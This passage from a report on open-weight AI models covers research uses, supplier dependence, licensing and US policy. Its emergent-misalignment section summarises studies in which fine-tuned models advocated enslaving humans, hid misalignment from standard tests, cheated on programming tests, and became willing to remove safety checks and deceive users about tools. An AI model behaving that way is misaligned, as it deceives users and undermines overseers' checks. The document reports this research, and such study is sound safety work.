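The weights also make controlled retraining possible. A researcher can train two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one respect, save both every few steps, and see when they diverge. Closed models allow much less control over training. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered three training methods and a few settings, and accepted up to 512 MB of data unless a user asked for more. Users could see the loss and accuracy during training but not the model's internals.

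Finally, a fixed local copy of a model lets others repeat an experiment exactly. By contrast, Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested ChatGPT on mathematics through its website and couldn't find out which version it was testing. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning service twice while Miller and colleagues were working on their own study.

### How often papers use them

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched for papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open-weight model families in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. The table uses their figure of 258, which counts some papers more than once because those papers used several families.

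| Use | Share of papers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Adapting the model to a task or field |
| Examination | 27% | Studying the weights or activations |
| Compression | 27% | Making the model smaller or less precise |
| Modification | 16% | Other changes, such as a faster attention step |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Adding broad knowledge, such as another language |
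| Combination | 8% | Merging models, or joining one to an image model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Measuring performance on particular chips |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Some of the work was about safety. For instance, a group in Singapore identified a few layers that mattered for refusing harmful requests and edited them to make the models harder to trick.

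For comparison, the CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting, and none fine-tuned either model. A separate search found only eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 family.

The contrast comes partly from the method, because the team discarded papers that only prompted an open model. The study therefore can't show what share of AI research needs weights, but it does show which kinds of research mostly can't be done with closed models. Some of this has changed since the sampled papers came out. For example, OpenAI's service now offers DPO, which it didn't then.

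Most of the people who benefit are those a sceptic would expect to be shut out of AI development. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, although academics also publish more than anyone else. Companies contributed to half, often with a university.

### A finding made through a closed model

The best-known recent safety finding from outside the frontier developers didn't depend on open weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues, a group centred on the small non-profit Truthful AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service. They trained it on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

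The group then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the model said AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. The training examples contained no such content. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In the field, "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want.

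On eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. The group ran the same experiment on an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and got harmful answers about 5% of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the group chose those eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the group had chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%.

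Even a 6% rate of harmful answers is surprising for a model fine-tuned only on bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises control experiments in which the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. In the educational version, the model still learned to write insecure code, but for someone who had asked for it. The bad code alone therefore can't explain the harmful answers, which seem to come from training the model to give such code to someone who expected working code.

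The experiment is also cheap to repeat on an open model. At 500 tokens each, 6,000 examples make 3 million tokens, and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about 40 minutes on one H100, or $1.30 at $2 an hour. But anyone who had tried it only on a small open model might have seen a few odd answers and moved on. The effect was hard to miss because the group could also fine-tune a much stronger closed model, and it could do that only because OpenAI sold the service.

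### What open weights added

Open weights became more important once people wanted to know why emergent misalignment happened. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that would still produce it. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. The effect also appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

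Turner and colleagues could even produce it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. At rank 1, the two thin matrices in LoRA shrink to one column, b, and one row, a, so the layer's output for an input x becomes

W′x = Wx + α(a · x)b

The trained change can only push the output along b, by an amount that depends on how well the input x matches a. It has 8,192 trained numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A researcher can switch the change off, scale it up, or check which inputs trigger it, none of which is possible through GPT-4o's fine-tuning service.

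A companion study by Soligo and colleagues calculated the difference in activations between misaligned and normal answers, much as in the lying example. Adding this difference to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better, including ones trained on other datasets. This suggested that different kinds of bad training data push a model in much the same direction.

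Other researchers could check that claim because they could download or retrain the models, and it turned out to be too broad. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2026) compared the directions from different datasets using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

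The Chicago group's less dramatic explanation is that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. Before fine-tuning, the group measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training prompts in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The published figures come from whichever layer fitted best, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Training data with the same content produced about half as much misalignment when the group wrote it as coding tasks instead of advice.

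Differences in training data may help explain why a half-billion-parameter model can misbehave even though, in tests with insecure code, only the largest models did so consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and seven never did. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite another group's results for Qwen3-32B, in which none of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, but about 42% were after training on bad medical advice.

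The researchers also found that people who fine-tune models can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and the misalignment appeared only after that. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have preserved at least 90% of the task performance and avoided the misalignment. The researchers could tell because they had saved copies of the open models throughout training. They had no such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they had to retrain it with a much lower learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

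Standard tests may make some remedies for misalignment look more effective than they are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. They appeared aligned when asked the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt put them in a coding context. This happened with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, so this hidden misalignment isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

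Very large open models have also become easier to access. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used Thinking Machines' training service to fine-tune a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, too large to fit on any ordinary university server. The model became less aligned after training on insecure code, as did a smaller Qwen model, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### What OpenAI did with the finding

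OpenAI's study, by Wang and colleagues, appeared in June 2025, about four months after the original. It reproduced the GPT-4o result and found the same effect in models trained on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

The company could run experiments that no outsider could. It repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and the misalignment was about as strong, so the effect can't simply come from weakening that training. It also produced misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. This result is harder to explain as copying, because a reward contains much less information than a written example.

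To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled the misalignment most strongly was usually active on speech by morally questionable characters. They called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that narrow training on bad answers strengthens a character that would give such answers. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because prompting a model to play an evil character doesn't produce the pattern of distance they found after fine-tuning.

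Some of the results have practical uses. Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to about zero. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic-persona feature was already more active, although the usual test questions showed no misalignment. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more willing to remove safety checks and to deceive users about tools they couldn't use.

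OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), credits Betley and colleagues and recommends the open-weight models of Turner and colleagues to other researchers. The announcement proposes an early-warning system for use during training, and the paper advises developers to check the data they use near the end of training. Neither document reports that OpenAI now does these things for the models it sells.

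OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that reactivating features that fine-tuning had weakened made misaligned models behave better. Outside researchers have also built on OpenAI's work. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar features in four open-weight models. By steering single features, they raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that matched the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) combines OpenAI's datasets with those of Betley, Turner and others in one benchmark.

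The finding clearly changed what OpenAI's researchers studied, and this influence is unusually well documented. The documents are weaker evidence that the finding also changed OpenAI's products or the checks a model has to pass before release.

### When an existing model isn't enough

Some safety questions are about pretraining, so adapting a finished model cannot answer them. One is whether a model pretrained without text about biological weapons is safer to release than one pretrained on such text and then trained to refuse requests about it. Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

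O'Brien and several of the same co-authors had tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project by EleutherAI and the UK government's AISI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter first flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove.

The filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered ones about topics related to biological threats and did as well on other topics. They also resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtering held up against this training more than ten times better than methods that developers apply after pretraining.

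By the standard rule, that attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 hours on one H100, and costs $28. Collecting the text would be much harder than paying for the chip. Still, a defence that can withstand $28 of computing is not guaranteed to stop a determined group with money, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole areas of science but does little to stop toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering could work at all for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

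This research cost far more than fine-tuning. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and costs roughly $51,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation. The team needed several models to compare, so the total was well into six figures. One of the partners was a government body. A university group with $30,000 could have fine-tuned dozens of open models, but that would not have answered the question.

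Frontier developers filter pretraining data for hazardous material, but the known examples don't trace to *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI filtered the data for its gpt-oss models, which it released in the same month as the study. According to the model card, it reused the filters from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Casper and colleagues report that an OpenAI team found this filtering ineffective. Researchers at Anthropic also published their own filtering experiments in 2025. The outside project may have strengthened the case for filtering, but developers had already started doing it.

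### SWE-bench: a university test that companies trained for

A test can influence developers more directly, because they use it to decide whether a new model is better than the last one. The clearest example is SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in 2023. The Princeton group later used it to test its SWE-agent scaffold. SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems that users reported in popular Python projects, along with the fixes that programmers eventually made. A model gets the project and the bug report, and has to change the code so that previously failing tests pass, without seeing those tests.

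Most coding tests at the time involved writing one short function. The best model on SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. SWE-bench was an excellent target for a developer that wanted to sell an AI programmer, because the tasks resembled paid work, a computer could mark them, and there was plenty of room to improve.

In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check SWE-bench's problems, because some had vague descriptions or unfair tests. It then worked with the original team to publish a cleaner set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also used the set in its safety framework to judge how well a model could work without supervision. Anthropic featured its SWE-bench Verified score prominently when it launched a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. Both companies' own publications show that they had changed what they measured.

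SWE-bench's effect on what companies built is harder to establish. They were selling coding assistants before 2023 and would have kept improving them, so scores would have risen anyway, and the climb from 2% isn't by itself evidence of influence. The test probably did affect what kind of coding they worked on, because it rewarded models that could find their way around a large project and check their own changes.

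On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* explain why. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which is always a risk when a test uses public code. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

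That makes at least 82 of the 500 problems faulty. If correct fixes fail on all of them, a programmer who hasn't seen the expected answers can score no more than about 84%, and a model that scores higher has probably learned those answers. A check by 93 people had missed these faults, so they reflect the difficulty of writing a good test as much as the original team's work.

The Princeton group could have created SWE-bench without open weights. It used public code and mostly tested models through their APIs. It also fine-tuned an open model from Meta, but the benchmark would have been just as useful to OpenAI and Anthropic without that extra experiment.

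### How strong the evidence is

The cases are listed from the strongest evidence of uptake to the weakest.

| Case | What frontier developers did | Whether others confirmed it | Whether it needed open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Adopted it, repaired it, advertised their scores and, at OpenAI, dropped it | Many groups used it, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults | No |
| Emergent misalignment | OpenAI cited it, reproduced it and continued the research | Yes, though results vary with the model and the data | Not for the discovery, but for most of the outside work on its causes |
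| *Deep Ignorance* | Filtered data too, on the basis of their own earlier work | Partly, since OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss did poorly | No, the team trained its own models |

Only SWE-bench is documented to have changed a developer's routine practice. The two cases with the most uptake both began with closed models, which weakens the argument that outsiders get their influence from open weights. One likely reason for the uptake is that a developer finds it hard to ignore a result about its own product. OpenAI could run Betley and colleagues' data on GPT-4o and see the harmful answers. If the group had reported only the weaker result in Qwen, OpenAI could more easily have assumed that its own models were different.

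## Dependence on the companies that release the weights

The final training run for s1 cost about $14, but it started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the standard rule, pretraining on that scale takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, that would cost nearly $8 million, more than 500,000 times as much as the final s1 run.

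Small actors' work with open weights has relied on base models that others paid to train. A few companies decide which base models exist. If those companies stopped releasing them, fine-tuning would stay cheap, but small actors would have no new ones to fine-tune.

### Who pays, and why they give models away

Chinese companies release most of the strong open models. The three most-used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The same report lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam as American open-weight models. Mint also lists Thinking Machines' Inkling and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1.

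Meinhardt and colleagues described four of the Chinese developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Who pays | What it hopes to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba itself, then worth about $380 billion | Cloud services that run its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Paid products for people who started with the free model |
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Models installed on clients' own machines, including local governments' |
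| Z.ai | Investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies | Similar installations, using other companies' clouds |

All four give the weights away hoping to sell something else, and Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how well this pays. The companies also have motives besides money. Their researchers gain standing abroad when they publish a good model, and a rival's open release puts pressure on everyone else. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

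The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since at least 2017, mostly by creating good conditions rather than paying developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that Beijing could change its mind quickly, for instance after a serious accident involving AI.

In the United States, much of the money for open-weight models comes from Nvidia, which builds its own and has invested heavily in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines. Its motive is probably to sell chips, which people need to run free models. Mint reports that the American open-weight sector is small apart from Nvidia and the start-ups it backs. An American university that avoided Chinese models would therefore often rely on models that Nvidia chooses to build or fund.

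### What the suppliers hold back

Several companies release the weights of good models but withhold those of better ones. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its largest language model of 2025, only as a service. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI and Google also give away smaller models and charge for their strongest ones. Meta used to be the main American supplier of open-weight models, but McQuade, a co-founder of Arcee, told the Wall Street Journal that he saw an opportunity when Meta seemed to shift its attention from Llama.

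Small actors may not lose much when companies withhold the weights of their largest models, because few of them could afford to fine-tune a model the size of Qwen3-Max. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so someone could probably fine-tune it with QLoRA on a single 24 GB card.

Moonshot is the big exception. Its Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when the company published the weights on July 27, 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 doesn't match the best closed models overall.

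A supplier can also hold back the pretrained-only checkpoint. Moonshot released Kimi K2 as both a pretrained-only checkpoint and a finished chat model, while OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only in finished form. Most people who build products want the finished model, but researchers sometimes need the pretrained-only checkpoint. Liu and colleagues, for example, could show that DeepSeek's model questioned its own work before any RL only because DeepSeek had released the checkpoint from that stage. A group can also give a model a different character more easily if it doesn't first have to undo the supplier's post-training.

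### The Kimi K3 licence

Suppliers loosened their licences during 2025. DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large commercial uses of its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the name "Kimi K2" on screen (Willison, 2026).

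For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI wrote stricter terms. Anyone may still copy, run, fine-tune and sell the model, but there are now two conditions for larger businesses:

1. A company that sells access to language models, for running or for fine-tuning, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if its revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. This counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue that has nothing to do with K3.
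2. The on-screen name is still compulsory above the old thresholds.

Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot or a hosting company it has certified. Selling a product with the model built in doesn't count as selling access. So a law firm that fine-tunes K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. A start-up with a contract-review tool built on K3 also owes nothing until the tool earns $20 million a month, when it has to display the name.

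The licence will affect small actors mostly through the prices that hosting companies charge. The weights alone take up 1.56 TB, enough to fill 20 H100 chips. Those chips would cost $500,000 at early-2025 prices, or about $350,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each, so nearly everyone will use a hosting company instead. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every company that resells models exceeds it. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking some of these companies for up to 30% of their revenue. A host that passed on the full 30% would have to charge $1.43 for what it could otherwise sell for $1.

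BestHub, a developer site and a weak source, gives a plausible reason for the change. Chinese cloud companies had been selling cheap coding subscriptions based on other developers' open models, undercutting the developers who had paid to train them. BestHub reports that MiniMax also limited commercial use of its M2.7 model, while keeping it free for personal projects and academic research. If more suppliers do the same, universities would be barely affected, but the best base model available to a start-up could cost more each year.

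### What a supplier can take back

A supplier can put worse terms on its next model or decide not to release it, but it has much less power over a model that people have already downloaded. The K3 licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot cancel it at will, and Moonshot couldn't delete the copies in any case.

The copies still become outdated, however. If every supplier stopped releasing weights today, a small actor would have a model about four months behind the frontier, and a year later the same model would be 16 months behind. If the frontier advanced 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap would then be nearly 19 points. A general coding assistant built on that model would probably be unsellable. A tool like Bridgewater's, whose task depends on private judgement, might still be useful. Research would suffer least, because the cause of a flaw in an old model is often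 worth knowing, and researchers can use an old model to show that a new training method works.

It would matter little if one supplier stopped releasing weights, since Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models. The greater risk to small actors is a change that affects most of these suppliers at once, such as a new Chinese government policy, American limits on chips, or the discovery that giving models away is unprofitable.

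### The price of independence

Arcee's Trinity Large gives an idea of the cost of doing without these suppliers. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, the company trained the base model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, and the project cost roughly $20 million. Mint reports that Arcee had raised $50 million in total, which would mean the project used about 40% of its funding rather than half.

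The run itself took 1.6 million GPU-hours (2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 24 hours). At the H100 prices that Denain and Wu use, that would cost $2.4 million to $4.9 million. B300s rent for more, but Arcee would have had to pay over $12 per GPU-hour to spend $20 million on this run alone. Much of the money presumably went on data, trial runs and later training.

Arcee released the reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under Apache 2.0. Its model card gives these scores:

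| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 76.3 | 89.2 |

Arcee spent $20 million on a model that came close to a leading closed model of early 2026 at using tools but was well behind it in science. Small distilled models similarly reason better than their knowledge would suggest.

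The price also doesn't include the risk of failure. Trinity Large has 256 specialised sub-networks, only four of which process any given token. In early runs, some sub-networks stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. Arcee was short of time, so it introduced six fixes at once. They worked, and the main run went smoothly, but a company with $50 million can't afford many failures on that scale. Arcee also had to cut the later training short because it had limited time on the chips.

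Arcee no longer needs permission from Alibaba or Moonshot to build on its own model, Trinity Large, but it still depended on other AI models to train it. Those models generated more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens, mostly by rewriting web pages.

More money doesn't guarantee a better model. Reflection has raised over $2 billion, 40 times as much as Arcee, but its model Beam still trails several Chinese open models.

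The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trains its own models with less money. Its Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the standard rule, pretraining the largest version takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.6 million. Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can trace a behaviour to the text it came from or rerun a stage of training with different data. Neither is possible with Kimi K3's weights alone. However, Olmo is far weaker than K3, and Ai2 also relies on large backers. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for its open models.

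A consortium of universities could afford to train another model like Olmo, and a well-funded start-up one like Trinity. Finding investors is harder than one would expect for sums of this size. Joe Floyd, an early backer of Arcee, told the Wall Street Journal that other investors repeatedly turned the company down because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received nearly two-thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2026.

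### The distillation dispute

American officials spent much of 2026 deciding how to respond to Chinese open models, and distillation was central to the argument. In an April 23 memorandum, the White House alleged that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to EconoTimes, it also described legitimate distillation as important to the field.

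Shepard and Eastland of Bloomberg report that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed on social media to have evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had distilled models unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

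Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against several Chinese companies. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six of them in September: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

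If the accusations are right, small actors depend on closed developers as well as open ones. A start-up that adapts K3 would rely on Moonshot, which would have relied on a closed model such as Claude to get so close to the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of American ones. If he is right, better defences against distillation could widen the gap between open and closed models even if no supplier changed its policy.

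Such defences are already appearing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a change that Anthropic made in October to stop users from editing a conversation's history, a practice that had made it easier to extract Claude's reasoning. Small actors also use distillation. The s1 team took its reasoning examples from a Google model, and a safeguard aimed at Moonshot would probably stop a university group as well. Small actors could instead distil from open-weight models such as R1, as long as those stay good enough.

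### Two letters and a reply

The startups that use Chinese models were the first to organise against a ban. On July 22, the Little Tech Association, a new group with about 200 members, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. The signatories included Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They wanted narrow safeguards instead of a broad ban and, according to Herald Business, argued that banning downloads wouldn't stop the models from spreading.

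Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the group, predicted that hundreds of companies would have to close immediately. He has an obvious interest, and many of those companies could probably switch to an American open model or a closed one. Switching would still cost them money and lower quality somewhat, and the expense might force a few to close. The White House didn't commit itself. Herald Business cites a Politico report that senior officials had discussed the issue but hadn't seriously considered an outright ban.

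A letter from much larger companies, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on July 24. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and smaller groups such as Arcee, Nous Research and EleutherAI. The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and opposed "premature restrictions" on open models. They wanted governments to address unlawful copying of closed models through specific legal and commercial rules, without restricting distillation in general.

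Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports. Some people, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of trying to hamper its competitors. In a post that Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He asked for three other things:

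1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation.
3. Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

His proposals would not apply to a university's fine-tuned model, and he supports exempting start-ups and academics from the tests. But the proposals could still affect the base model. Chip controls are meant to slow the Chinese developers who train most of the strong open models, so a small actor might see fewer or weaker releases even if no law mentioned open weights.

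### What Washington did

On the same day as the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, though the public didn't learn of the order until October 19. The order also covers other companies' products that build on DeepSeek's technology (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). Agencies can apply for exceptions, and national security systems come under separate rules.

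DHS objected mainly to data reaching servers in China and to flaws in DeepSeek's phone app. Neither problem arises when a company runs downloaded weights on its own machines in the United States. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malicious code or other weaknesses, and those would matter wherever the models ran.

The clause about other companies' products matters most to small actors. A start-up that sold agencies a tool built on DeepSeek's R1 would have to replace the model or lose those customers. The clause's effect is less clear for a tool built on one of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, since those started as Alibaba's or Meta's models. DeepScaleR started from one of these distilled models. A cautious supplier to the government might avoid R1 and everything derived from it.

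China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke the order, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry also objected to American sanctions, announced the same day, on five Chinese entities. Those sanctions concerned trade secrets that a former Google engineer allegedly stole, not the release of open models.

Private companies have so far faced investigation and political pressure, but no ban. In April, two House committee chairmen began investigating American firms that use Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to DoorDash, and to Cursor's maker about Composer 2. In a July 29 letter, Senator Tom Cotton told Lutnick that he was worried about American companies' growing reliance on such models (Cotton, 2026).

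On November 18, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to Hindustan Times, which carried the report, it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. The government might have had to post such a notice too, because Reuters had found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

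A rule on computing power may have more effect on future models. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American computing technology through data centres in other countries, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If Chinese developers had been training models that way, the restriction could delay or weaken the next ones. It is hard to know how much they relied on this access. Moonshot, for example, hasn't disclosed which chips it used to train K3.

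As of mid-November, an American company could still legally download K3 and build on it, but would have been wise to have a second base model ready.

### The safety case for limits

The general argument for limiting some releases is that a developer gives up control it would have over a closed model. The owner of a closed model can cut off anyone it finds misusing it and can correct a flaw for everyone at once. A developer that has released the weights can do neither. It can't see how people use their copies, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards out. Even the signatories of the July 24 letter accept that modified versions are hard to trace and that the original developer has lost control.

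Amodei points out that banning American businesses from using the models would do little to prevent misuse, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls still work only if they apply at the right points. A government that wants to prevent misuse has to act before the weights are released, which is why testing keeps coming up.

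The signatories reply that relying on a few closed models is dangerous too. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, its owner can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. When most people depend on the same two or three models, one failure affects all of them. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that more flaws come to light when more people can examine a model.

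Research on emergent misalignment gives some support for this. A group at the University of Chicago corrected an early explanation of it because they could download the models and check. But they were studying a flaw in ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't show that wide access to a model with dangerous abilities helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does. His example is biology, where an attack might take little time to prepare and a defence could take years. Software is probably more favourable to defenders, since a company can write and distribute a fix in days. The answer may well differ between fields, which is a reason to test for particular dangers rather than ban or permit all open weights.

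Testing would still have a downside for small actors. Testers would have to be stricter with open models, because a closed model that narrowly failed could still go on sale with closer monitoring, which isn't possible for an open one. The strongest open models would be the first to fail. Chinese developers would also have to take part for testing to be effective, as Amodei accepts. American policy is well short of requiring such tests. EconoTimes reports that an executive order of June 2 asked agencies to set up a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models and ruled out using it as a basis for compulsory licences.

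Everyone who has taken a prominent position in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft sells the servers on which people run open ones. Small actors' interests only partly overlap with theirs. Small actors want companies to keep releasing open models, and they would also suffer if a disaster involving one led governments to stop all such releases.

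### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

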